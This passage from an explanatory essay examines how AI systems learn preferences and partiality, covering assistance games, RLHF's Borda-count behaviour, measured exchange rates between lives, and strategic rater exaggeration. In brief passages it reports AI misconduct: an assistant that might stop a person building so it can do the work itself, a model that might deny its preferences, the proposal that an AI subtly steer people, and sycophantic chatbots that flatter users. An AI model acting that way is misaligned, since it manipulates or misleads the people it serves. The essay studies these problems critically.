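3. Group similar fragments, and use machine learning to extend each group to situations that she has never considered.
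4. Put the groups on a common scale and add them up.
5. Raise or lower the weights according to her preferences about her own preferences, such as a wish to be less jealous.
6. Check the result against general worries that don't fit into the sum, such as whether it would lead to a disaster.

Suppose one of Ana's fragments, with weight 5, favours the clinic seeing Ben today, and another, with weight 3, favours seeing the sickest child first. If Cora is sicker than Ben, the sum favours Ben by 5 to 3. But if Ana also wishes she were fairer, and that wish doubles the second weight, the sum favours Cora by 6 to 5. So whoever decides how much such wishes count also decides which child Ana "really" wants seen first. Armstrong hopes that these design choices won't matter much as long as every version avoids disasters. This is plausible for a disaster that nearly all of Ana's fragments oppose, but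 not for a close decision about an appointment.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't rule out the plan, because it is about behaviour and fragments are in people's heads. Armstrong accepts that treating fragments as preferences is itself a normative assumption. Fragments could also distinguish some attitudes that lead to the same choices. For example, the thought "I wish Eva's house were smaller than mine" is quite different from not caring much about Eva.

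A machine can't see Ana's thoughts. Armstrong suggests that better brain scans might one day help, and that until then people's statements are good evidence when they are likely to tell the truth. Envy may be one of the feelings people are least likely to admit to, so the method would be weakest in a case where designers need it.

One reader said that he valued the existence of good conscious experiences but had no idea how to extend this value to every physical system, and doubted that machine learning could do it for him. Armstrong agreed that it couldn't yet, and said the problem belonged to an earlier stage, working out what the ideas in people's heads refer to. Ana's wish for Ben to have a good life raises a similar problem, since she may have no clear idea what a good life would be for him at forty.

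Another reader pointed out that once we have chosen a procedure like this, there are no separate "actual preferences" to check its results against. If two designers' procedures gave different answers about Ana, we could ask her which she liked better, but her reply would be just another fragment.

A third reader asked about wanting somebody to love you. Armstrong replied that this is an ordinary preference about the outside world. The reader answered that we would still have to know what counts as being loved, which might depend on how the other person behaves, what they say or what they feel. If Ana wants Ben to love her, the machine needs a theory of Ben's preferences to understand hers.

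Armstrong also expects that many people would reject a machine's account of their preferences simply because a machine had produced it. He suggested that they might accept it more readily if they helped to construct it, and that it might even be right for the AI to steer them towards it subtly. One reader objected that people who found out would rebel even more, and it is hard to see how manipulating Ana in this way could count as learning what she wanted. The plan also produces only one person's utility function, and a bigot's would be bigoted. Armstrong would remove hostile preferences before combining different people's functions, much as Russell would.

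### How researchers test these machines

Researchers can't observe Ana's true caring factor directly, so they usually begin with simulated people whose rewards they have chosen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a grid on which some squares were worth more than others. A simulated person steered a robot around it for the first half of the game, and then the robot started from a random square and chose its own path. They tested 500 randomly chosen rewards in each condition and measured the robot's regret, which is the reward it lost by not knowing the true values. The robot did better when the person showed it several good areas than when she went straight to the best one and stayed there. It also learned most when it assumed that she was fairly but not perfectly rational. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues,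 2018) made such games much faster to solve and dropped the assumption that the person is rational.

These tests are too easy if the machine's model of the person exactly matches the simulated person. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) therefore gives its assistant a model of the user that differs from the program that simulates the user. The assistant has to decide whether to act or to ask a question first, and both carry a penalty.

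Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues went further by including real people in *AssistanceZero* (2025). Their assistance game takes place in a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. A person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see, so the blueprint is θ. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints, whereas earlier studies had fewer than 20 possible goals. Both players gain a point for each block that either one correctly places or removes, and both lose a point for each mistake.

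Laidlaw and colleagues first needed a model of how people build. They recorded 18 sessions in which five people built houses, with an experienced player helping in half of the sessions, and compared eight models with what the people did. Two models that assumed people maximise their reward built much faster than the real builders and predicted their moves badly. Models that only copied people predicted well but built too slowly, because their small errors accumulated. The most useful models combined copying with planning. The researchers trained an assistant with each of the eight models, then paired each assistant with the other seven models to test how it coped with a builder unlike the one it had learned from.

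A standard method that learns by trial and error did poorly because most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it more or less stopped placing them. The paper's method, AssistanceZero, predicts the blueprint and the person's next moves separately and then plans ahead. The paper compares the resulting assistant with one that learned by imitating an expert helper, over 1,000 rounds with a simulated person.

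| Assistant | How much of the house the pair finished | Simulated person's building actions | Assistant's share of the house |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Trained in the assistance game | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In the trial with real people, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with each of the two AI assistants and with a human expert, in random order. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated the helpfulness of the assistance-game assistant at 3.1, the imitator at 1.7 and the human at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with the assistance-game assistant than on their own. Participants were impressed that it learned from corrections, removing the other wrong blocks after somebody had removed one or two.

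Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. It built slightly more, but they warned that such an assistant might have a reason to stop the person from building so that it could do the work itself. If Ana's assistant were rewarded only for what it did for Ben, it might have a similar reason to keep her away from him.

Newer work has extended these methods to other tasks. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) deletes details from a description of an image and rewards an assistant for recovering them from simulated users, who may run out of patience. It then tests the assistant with real users. In the running example of *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a person and a robot take turns placing blocks, and only the person knows which shape they are building.

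Another approach avoids the problem by not trying to learn the person's goal. The method in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains an assistant to write the predictable parts of a text or program and leave the important decisions to the person. The aim is to get her quickly to a point where she has many choices. This would suit Ana when she has forms to fill in, and her assistant wouldn't need to know whom the forms were for. But an assistant that gave her as many choices as possible might also hold places at six clinics, which would leave Cora with fewer choices.

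These assistants have helped one person make a house, an image or a shape, but none has had to help someone whose goal was another person's welfare. Villin and Dimitrakakis come closest, because they infer how much agents care about others, but that is only the first part of what Ana's assistant or the clinic's scheduler would have to do.

Simulation would be a natural place to start. Researchers could give a simulated Ana caring factors of 0.5 for Ben and 0.1 for Cora, along with some envy of Eva. They could then let a machine observe her behaviour and see how it divided its help among the four of them. In a second test, Ana could act out of duty while the machine still assumed affection, which would show who was worse off because of the mistake.

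A trial with people would be harder to design. In the Minecraft study the blueprint settled which blocks were right, but there is no such standard for how much a mother cares about her son. Experimenters could create one by paying a participant 50 pence for every pound that one stranger received and 10 pence for every pound that another did. But the participant would then know her caring factors as exact numbers, which Ana doesn't.

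## What happens when many people's choices train one system

The assistants in those experiments learned from one person at a time. A commercial chatbot learns from thousands of people, and its developer usually pools their choices without recording who made which. If each person favours somebody, the chatbot might end up favouring everyone a little, nobody at all, or whoever is most popular.

### From comparisons to one score

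Most developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback, according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026). They start with a model that has learned to predict text. They then train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers, using raters' picks between pairs of answers. The scores are fitted to make the recorded picks as likely as possible under the rule of noisy choice described earlier. Because the reward model is a neural network, it can also score answers that no rater has seen. The developers use it to score what the chatbot writes, and adjust the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

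The reward model's input includes the request and the answer but nothing about the rater. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' picks but is missing from that input, such as a rater's income, her nationality or the person she had in mind. They proved that when hidden context varies, the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, which is the share of raters who prefer an answer to a rival, averaged over all its rivals. The name comes from a voting rule in which, with three candidates, a voter's favourite gets two points, her next choice one and her last choice none.

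This is because the scores fit best when the number of wins they predict for each answer matches the number the raters gave it. Predicting more wins for an answer requires giving it a higher score, so answers that won more often score higher. The proof assumes unlimited data in which raters compare every pair equally often, and it adds a small penalty on large scores so that there is always a single best fit.

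Suppose a parent asks a chatbot for help getting her son the clinic's open appointment. Answer A is a forceful message to the clinic, answer B is a plain description of his symptoms, and answer C is advice to wait a day. Sixty per cent of the raters prefer A to B and B to C. The other 40 per cent prefer B to C and C to A.

| Answer | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
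| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.31 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.62 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −0.93 |

B has the highest score, although majorities prefer A to B and A to C. The scores predict that raters would choose B over A 58 per cent of the time, but 60 per cent of them chose A. The rule of noisy choice assumes that everyone shares one ranking and sometimes makes mistakes, but no single ranking fits these raters. A chatbot that maximised the score would always write B, the plain description.

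That may be a sensible compromise, since B is nobody's last choice and A is the last choice of 40 per cent. But if raters had seen only A and B, A would have won by 60 to 40. So how politely the chatbot treats the clinic could depend on whether somebody included C, an answer that hardly anyone wanted.

Pooling people's choices also loses information about how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of the students come from rich families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from poor families. Suppose that 80 per cent of the students are rich, and that including the information is worth −1 point to each rich student and 20 points to each poor one. On average, including it is worth 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points per student. But 80 per cent of the students would choose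 an answer without it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count amounts to replacing each rater's utility for an answer with its percentile among all the answers she might have seen, and then averaging. So the most a rater can do for an answer is rank it first. A mother with a caring factor of 5 for her son has the same influence as one with a caring factor of 0.5 if they rank the answers in the same order. This is very different from the sum in Harsanyi's theorem, and a better way of fitting the scores wouldn't always recover that sum, because comparisons don't contain enough information. But limiting each rater's influence has the advantage that it would restrain Nozick's utility monster, and Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

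### Favouritism that cancels and favouritism that doesn't

Suppose 1,000 parents, each with one child, judge which of two of their children should get an appointment. One child would gain 13 units of benefit from it and the other 10. Only two of the parents have a tie to either child. The mother of the child who would gain 10 picks him, and the other 999 parents pick the child who would gain more. Every parent is partial, but they favour different children, so their partiality has almost no effect on the result.

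Now suppose the raters come from two countries, 700 from the North and 300 from the South, and each gives one and a half times as much weight to gains for patients from her own country. A Northern patient would gain 10 and a Southern patient 13. The Northerners count these gains as 15 and 13, so they choose the Northern patient, who wins by 70 per cent to 30.

| Raters | Share who pick the patient who gains more | Patient with the higher score |
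|---|---|---|
| 1,000 parents who favour different children | 99.9% | The one who gains more |
| 500 Northerners and 500 Southerners | 50% | Neither |
| 700 Northerners and 300 Southerners | 30% | The Northerner |

The gap between the two patients' scores in the last row is ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. A system that maximised the score would treat the Northerner in all such cases, not just 70 per cent of them, unless the Southern patient stood to gain more than 15. With 51 per cent Northerners the gap would be only 0.04, but the system would still choose the Northern patient. Chatbots don't maximise their scores perfectly, so the effect would be weaker in practice, but training would still push them towards the majority.

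Personal ties cancel out only if everybody has about the same number of people close to them in the pool. If five of Ben's relatives are among 1,000 raters and the other 995 split evenly between him and Cora, Ben gets 50.25 per cent of the picks. This would matter only in a near tie, and a developer could exclude the relatives. A national majority is harder to exclude, because it may include nearly all the raters. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that raters have often been crowdworkers, technology workers and students, mostly from rich Western countries.

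Parents favour different children, but most of them agree that a parent may put her own child first, and pooling their choices preserves that agreement. If raters see a request from a mother who wants help for her son, many will prefer the answer that helps her, whoever she is. A chatbot trained on their choices would have no special concern for Ben, but it would help Ana get him the appointment, and it would do the same for Cora's mother if she had access to it.

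### Measuring whom a model favours

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models value people unequally. It used much the same method on the models' choices that developers use on raters' choices. The researchers gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as a fall in global poverty or receiving a kayak, and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as a reply. They generally asked each question ten times, put the outcomes in both orders, and used the answers to fit a utility to each outcome.

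To compare people, they varied the number of lives at stake in different countries and fitted a curve for each country,

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

where N is the number of lives. They then worked out how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, about 10 American lives were worth one Japanese life, and about 10 Christian lives were worth one atheist's. The model also ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. Mazeika and colleagues say that it might deny any such preference when asked outright.

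An exchange rate of 10 to 1 can come from a strong preference for one country, or from a mild preference combined with little sensitivity to how many people are saved. If the curves for two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of (the difference in b) / a. With a difference of 0.5 in b, an a of 0.22 gives an exchange rate of about 10, and an a of 1 gives about 1.6.

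The result is also weak evidence that models adopt their raters' favouritism. If mostly Western raters had passed on their national loyalties, we would expect the models to value American lives more highly. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models from different developers had more similar utilities, and they suspect this is because the models' initial training text overlaps. They didn't trace any of these values back to raters' choices. A model could learn unequal concern for people from that text before any rater compares two answers.

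Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, doubt that such measurements reveal stable values. They gave five leading models 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They then reversed the order of the possible answers, or asked for the answer in words instead of a number. These changes don't affect the meaning of a question, but they often moved the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Khan and colleagues repeated part of the work on exchange rates and let the model say it was indifferent, its main findings no longer held.

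Mazeika and colleagues had found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded and relabelled the options, or put long software logs before the questions. They also noticed that models sometimes pick "A" whichever outcome it stands for. They treat this as a sign of indifference when a model has to choose, and they average over both orders of the options so that it counts as an even split. But all of these checks kept the forced choice, which Khan and colleagues changed.

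Both groups could be right. A model might lean slightly towards Japan when it has to choose, and report indifference when it is allowed to. The clinic's scheduler has to choose when two patients need one appointment, so a slight lean would decide every close case in the same direction. The simplest remedy would be to let it report a tie and then toss a coin. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the exchange rates may no longer apply, but the disagreement about how to measure them remains.

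Mazeika and colleagues also tried to replace a model's values with those of a simulated citizens' assembly. For each question, they had a language model play six citizens, with ages, jobs and incomes drawn from the American census, and they trained a small Llama model to match the votes. On questions it hadn't seen in training, the Llama model agreed with the majority 90.6 per cent of the time, up from 73.2 per cent. So developers can change the values that such tests measure, but the new values include the assembly's own partiality. All the simulated citizens were American, so a loyalty that most Americans share would survive the vote, as would any loyalty that the model playing them wrongly attributed to Americans.

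### When people know that a system is learning from them

These calculations assume that raters pick honestly, but under the Borda count they can gain by lying. The 60 per cent who wanted the forceful message, A, got the plain description, B. If they pretend to prefer C to B, then for every 100 raters A gets 120 points, C gets 100 and B gets 80, so A wins. If the other 40 per cent then pretend that C is their favourite, C gets 140 points, A gets 120 and B gets 40. The chatbot tells the parent to wait a day, although every rater thinks a plain description would have been better.

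*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem in an assistance game with several people. Each person knows her own reward and shows the robot what she likes through her own actions. The robot then tries to maximise the sum of everyone's rewards. In a game with only one person, she and the robot have the same goal, so she has every reason to teach it well, but when there are several people, each wants the robot to maximise her own reward rather than the sum.

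Suppose Ana and Dan share a robot with 10 free hours a week, to divide between Ben and Dan's daughter. Ana wants Ben to get 7 of them, and Dan wants him to get 4. Each demonstrates a division, and the robot copies the average. If both are honest, Ben gets 5.5 hours. Ana can do better by demonstrating 10, because the average of 10 and 4 is 7. But if Dan expects this, he will demonstrate 0, and Ben will get 5 hours. The robot will have wrongly learned that Ana wants Ben to get all the hours and Dan wants him to get none.

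Fickinger and colleagues show that a common method of learning from demonstrations works in a similar way, by matching the average features of what people do. They also show that a computer can quickly find the best misleading demonstration. A better learning method can't fully solve the problem. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1978 that a method of collective choice can give everyone a strategy that is best whatever the others do only if it restricts the choice to two outcomes, lets one person decide, or picks at random between methods of these kinds.

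The incentive to exaggerate depends on how much people's tastes differ. In an earlier paper with the same title, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) had two simulated people demonstrate routes across a grid. The second person did best by being honest when the first liked something she also liked, but she did better by demonstrating a misleading route when the first liked only something she had no interest in. Ana would therefore have more reason to exaggerate to a robot she shared with a stranger than to one she shared with Ben's grandmother.

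Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, is a real example of exaggeration. It learned from the people who talked to it, and in less than 24 hours pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks by sending it many extreme messages. They had no reason to hold back because their accounts were anonymous and they didn't have to live with what they taught it. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had been reading people's work accounts.

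Their remedy is to learn from actions that matter to the people who take them. They call a game "collegial" if people earn a large enough part of their reward through their own actions. Each person then maximises

β × (her reward from her own demonstration) + (her reward from what the robot does afterwards)

where β is the weight she puts on her own demonstration. Suppose rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M. If she demonstrates anything other than what she likes best, she loses at least 1 point on her own demonstration, which counts as β. The most she can gain by steering the robot is M. So if β is greater than M, she does best by being honest, however the robot uses what it learns.

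A smaller β is often enough. Suppose Ana and Dan each have the robot to themselves for some weeks before it starts to divide its hours, and each loses a point for every hour by which a week differs from what they want. If Ana demonstrates 10 hours instead of 7, she loses 3 points in each of her own weeks and gains 1.5 points in each week the robot divides. She doesn't benefit from lying if she has at least half as many weeks as the robot does. With N people, this threshold falls from 1/2 to 1/N, because each person moves the average less. But if k of them lie together, it rises to k/N, so a large group with the same loyalty is again the hardest case.

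Fickinger and colleagues calculated the effect for three people voting on three options. When voting did not directly affect the voters, a third of the possible preferences gave someone a reason to consider how the others would vote. When each voter also received her reward for the option she voted for, with a β of 1, the share fell to a ninth.

Even honest demonstrations may not give the robot enough information. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. Each would demonstrate her favourite, which has a combined value of 0.6, and the robot would never learn that the middle option has a combined value of 0.8. Fickinger and colleagues propose that the robot let each person benefit from an option only the first time she picks it, so that she has a reason to demonstrate her second and third choices.

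A collegial game removes only the incentive to exaggerate. If Ana honestly wants Ben to have 7 hours, the robot will learn this, and her love for him will still count in the sum. Paid raters are in nearly the opposite position, because they seldom have to use the answer they pick. Most probably have little reason to lie about a recipe, but a rater who cares strongly about a war or an election could favour her own side with no loss to herself. A user who chooses between two drafts of a letter she is about to send has more reason to be honest.

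### What people ask for, and what they think is fair

Developers could ask people directly what they want from AI. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed 1,500 answers from an earlier survey that asked English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries to describe, in two to five sentences, how an AI system should always behave. Truthfulness came up most often, in 49 per cent of the answers. Friendliness and helpfulness came next with 23 per cent, and 21 per cent asked for safety from harm.

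Favouritism hardly came up. By the researchers' count, 2 people asked for loyalty and 82 for obedience, while 173 asked for equality or social justice. Another 265 people objected to systems that are biased or try to influence their users. But the survey asked for principles that an AI system should follow in any task, so people may have been thinking of a public service rather than an assistant that knew their children. People also tend to leave out whatever they take for granted. The figures are approximate, since two researchers who sorted the same sample of answers agreed only moderately (0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

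What people ask for can also differ from what they pick. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the conversations that participants had with chatbots and found 12 replies that made factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. In two cases, the participant had chosen the reply with the most errors. Similarly, a rater could sincerely ask for fairness and then pick the answer that was kinder to her own country. A reward model fitted to such picks would learn this favouritism rather than the fairness it would learn from the written principles.

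Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked Americans how to combine the interests of groups. In each scenario a health department had three proposals, which would benefit three equally large groups by different amounts, for instance by making medical visits cheaper. Participants chose the proposal that they thought was the best compromise. The researchers wrote scenarios in which adding up the benefits gave one answer and multiplying them, as in Nash's solution, gave another. For example:

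| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 101 | 101 | 1 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Two | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The first proposal has the larger sum and the second has the larger product, because a group that gets almost nothing sharply lowers the product. The experiment had four versions, with 102 participants in each. In the version with numbers alone, 116 of 216 answers matched the product and 37 matched the sum. In the versions that also showed charts of the proposals, between 145 and 165 answers matched the product and between 24 and 38 matched the sum. The product also matched participants' answers better than either a rule based only on the worst-off group or a sum with a penalty for inequality.

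Some participants may not have understood the numbers without charts. In that version, when the sum and the product favoured the same proposal, only 56 of 132 answers picked it, and guessing would have given 44. The results with charts are more convincing. All the participants were judging groups of strangers, so the experiment shows what people find fair when nobody they love is involved. A mother might have preferred the sum if her son was in the first group, and would have had even more reason to prefer the product if he was in the third.

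If these intuitions are right, pooling is a poor way to combine groups. A pool that is 70 per cent Northern can leave Southerners with almost nothing, which would make the product of the groups' scores very low. To use the product, a developer would have to know which group each rater belonged to and fit separate scores for each group. The scores would also need a common scale, because a group whose members all agree gets very large scores and a divided group gets small ones, however much their members care.

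### Separate scores for separate people

If the reward model takes in information about the rater, the context is no longer hidden, and the model can score the same answer differently for Ana and Dan. In the clinic message example, 60 per cent of people would get the forceful version and 40 per cent the plain one, so everyone would get their first choice. Poor students would hear about the Pell Grant, but rich ones wouldn't.

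In the survey, 12 per cent of respondents asked for systems that adapt, some to the situation and others to the user, while about 1 per cent said they didn't want personalisation. One person asked for answers that matched their religious views. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also describe work by Kumar and colleagues, who trained models on data from particular Reddit communities and found that the communities preferred the results.

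Personalisation brings back the favouritism that pooling had removed. Among the 1,000 parents, Ana's preference for Ben was one pick against 999. A reward model fitted to her picks alone would learn that she prefers whatever helps Ben, and an assistant that maximised it would be close to the loyal AI that Russell rejected. The assistant might favour Ben even more than Ana does. If she always chose Ben over Cora when the two would gain about the same, the model might not learn how much Cora would have to gain before Ana chose her instead.

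A model fitted to one group reflects that group's shared loyalty more strongly. In the mixed pool, 70 per cent of raters chose the Northern patient. In a pool of Northerners all of them do, with no Southern choices to offset theirs. Each country would then get an assistant that favoured its own patients, which might be harmless when the assistant translates a poem but not when it helps decide where to send a vaccine.

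A compromise is to personalise within limits. Kirk and colleagues propose that people should be able to adjust a model to their own taste as long as it doesn't break certain rules of the community. One way to do this would be to mix the two scores:

score = (1 − α) × pooled score + α × personal score

The forceful message scored 0.31 in the pool and the plain one 0.62. If Ana's personal scores are 2 and 1, the assistant writes the forceful message once α is above about 0.24. But a strong enough personal score can outweigh any pool score, including a low one for a lie about Ben's temperature. A separate rule against lying, like the rules for an assistant's role, would hold at any value of α.

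Developers who don't know who their raters are can still find out where those raters disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. They tested it on a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, without telling the model which was which. In one version, differences between answers explained 53 per cent of the variation in scores for both kinds of choice combined, compared with 89 per cent for the helpfulness choices alone and 77 per cent for the harm choices alone.

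One way to handle disagreement among raters is to train a reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer, then judge the answer by the low end of that range. An answer that some raters strongly disliked would then do badly. In one test, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful reply on 25 per cent of prompts designed to trick chatbots. With the best version of the new method this fell to 13 per cent, and the model became only slightly worse at judging helpfulness. The same method could flag an answer that raters from one country liked and raters from another hated, and the developer could then write a rule for such cases instead of letting the larger country decide. But it would miss a loyalty that all the raters shared, because they wouldn't disagree.

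How far to personalise also depends on whom an answer affects. If Ana likes short replies, a personal score can give her them without affecting anyone else. But a clinic's booking system that told parents what they most wanted to hear would promise the same appointment to every parent who wanted it, though only one could have it.

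## Assistants for people with families, friends and other commitments

A model fitted to Ana's choices would learn to predict them, but people don't always choose what they think is right. Surveys about driverless cars show that what people choose and what they think is right can differ widely when their own family is at risk.

### The car people want others to buy

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran six online surveys of Americans for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015). They asked people to imagine a driverless car that can't avoid killing someone. For example, it might have to either hit ten pedestrians or swerve and kill its own passenger.

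In one survey, 76 per cent of 182 people said it would be more moral to sacrifice the passenger. Support depended on how many lives this would save, and 23 per cent of another 451 people approved when it would save only one pedestrian.

A further 259 people imagined riding with someone else, in some cases a member of their family. Having a relative in the car made them less willing to call it moral for the car to sacrifice its passengers, though their average rating was still above the middle of the scale. But when asked how likely they would be to buy a car that would sacrifice them and their relative, their median answer was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that always protected its passengers.

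This is the same kind of trap that Ana's and Dan's assistants fell into. If everyone buys the protective car, more people die than if everyone buys the other one, and the dead will include buyers' own children who were out walking.

A government could require cars that minimise deaths, but most people in the surveys opposed this. In the last survey, some of the 393 participants imagined their own child in the car, and the median likelihood of buying one was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues cite an estimate that driverless cars could prevent up to 90 per cent of accidents, so slower sales might cause more deaths than the law prevented. Suppose a country has 1,000 road deaths a year, and we crudely treat those medians as the percentages of drivers who switch. At the 90 per cent rate, driverless cars would prevent 531 deaths without the law and 189 with it. To offset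 this, the law would have to save 342 people a year in the rare cases where a car cannot avoid killing someone.

Later experiments confirm that people prefer to save more lives, at least among strangers. In the virtual driving study *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017), people mostly steered to hit as few pedestrians as possible. For *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues collected about 40 million decisions through an online game and found strong preferences for saving more people and for saving the young. Neither study included choices between strangers and the participants' own children.

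The purchase figures only record what people said in 2015 about cars they couldn't yet buy, and Bonnefon and colleagues warn that opinions might change. But if the pattern holds, a machine that learned from Ana's purchases would infer that she wants a car that protects Ben no matter what, while one that learned from her opinions would infer the opposite. Both would be right, because she wants one rule for everybody and an exception for her son. A carmaker can sell that exception to every parent, but then none of their cars would follow the rule.

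### What people expect of an AI friend, carer or assistant

Ana might use the same assistant as a secretary in the morning and a confidante at night. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) argues that what counts as good behaviour for an assistant depends on which role it is filling. The paper starts from a model of human relationships with four functions: care (meeting someone's needs without expecting anything back), transaction (keeping a fair balance of benefits), hierarchy (one person having authority over the other) and mating (sex and finding a partner).

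People expect different things of different relationships. *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* (Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which a representative sample of Americans said that siblings should care for each other a great deal, without keeping track of what they owe each other or giving orders. They expected less care between a boss and an employee, but more keeping track and more orders. These expectations were better than genetic relatedness or social closeness at predicting how a different sample judged particular acts. For example, people thought it worse to ignore someone's emotional needs in relationships where they expected a lot of care, such as friendship.

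On this model, Ana would owe her boss and a cousin different things even if she had the same caring factor for both.

It is less clear what people expect of AI in the same roles. Reinecke and colleagues propose to ask people how far each function should apply when an AI system is the colleague, tutor or friend, and then test whether the answers predict how they judge its behaviour. They had not yet run the study. One finding they cite suggests that the results may be inconsistent, since people may act as though AI systems have desires, such as a desire for money, while denying that the systems have them.

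Earp and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a chatbot that he is lonely and depressed and has nobody to talk to. The chatbot replies that it can't discuss his personal life and suggests that he look elsewhere. This might be a reasonable limit for a maths tutor, but it would be a serious failure in an app that screens people for mental illness.

An AI friend also differs from a human one in ways that affect the user's other relationships. It doesn't get tired and probably has no needs of its own, so the user never has to do anything for it. Earp and colleagues worry that people may become dependent on AI friends, or begin to expect their families to be as tireless and undemanding. They also point out that a company runs every AI friend and shapes what it does. People who confide in a human friend don't normally have to consider whether someone is paying that friend.

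### Flattery and family quarrels

People already ask chatbots for advice about their quarrels. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which nearly half of respondents under 30 had asked AI for relationship advice. The researchers wanted to know whether the advice was good for the relationships.

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them too readily. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading AI models for sycophancy using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged the writer to be at fault in every post. On average, the models responded that the writer was not at fault in 51 per cent of cases.

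The researchers then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum, about matters such as relatives, housework or children. Each read a reply from an AI system that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In the other, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives, such as one in which they had excluded somebody, and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified.

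Willingness to make amends is the average of three answers, on whether the person should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The table gives the estimated effect of the flattering replies compared with the critical ones, on scales from 1 to 7.

| What people reported | Imagined dispute | Their own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| How right they had been | +2.07 | +1.03 |
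| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the AI system again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

People who received flattering replies were surer of themselves and less willing to put things right, and they rated the replies more highly. Cheng and colleagues also found that the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. Participants called the flattering chatbot "objective" and "fair" about as often as the critical one.

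The size of the effect is harder to interpret. Everyone talked to either a flattering chatbot or a critical one, with no balanced chatbot or chatbot-free group for comparison, so the critical one may have caused some of the difference by making people more apologetic. People also reported what they intended to do, not what they did. And an apology isn't always the right outcome, since some of the people who described their own disputes may have been in the right. But the flattering chatbot took everyone's side regardless of the facts, so it must have misled at least some of them.

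In the version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the same pattern from three experiments with 2,405 people. Warnings don't seem to help much. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the effect remained when the researchers told people the replies came from AI, and also when the replies had a neutral tone. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, told Stanford University (2026) that users already know these models flatter them.

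### Why approval in the moment can damage a tie

Suppose Ana has quarrelled with her sister, Eva, whom she loves, and wants more than to feel better. She asks a chatbot for advice, and it can either tell her that she was right or ask how the evening looked to Eva.

| | Ana's rating of the answer | Chance that the sisters make up | Value to Ana, if making up is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You were right" | 6 | 30% | 3 |
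| "How did it look to Eva?" | 5.5 | 50% | 5 |

Under the noisy choice rule with a β of 1, people like Ana would pick the flattering answer about 62 per cent of the time, because it scores half a point higher. A chatbot that maximised a score fitted to those picks would always give that answer. Ana would then gain half a point of approval and lose 2 points of something she cares about much more. This happens because the chatbot has learned what Ana likes to hear in a conversation from which Eva is absent, not because it is too loyal to Ana. Her utility includes Eva's well-being and their friendship, so even a purely loyal AI would have a reason to ask about Eva.

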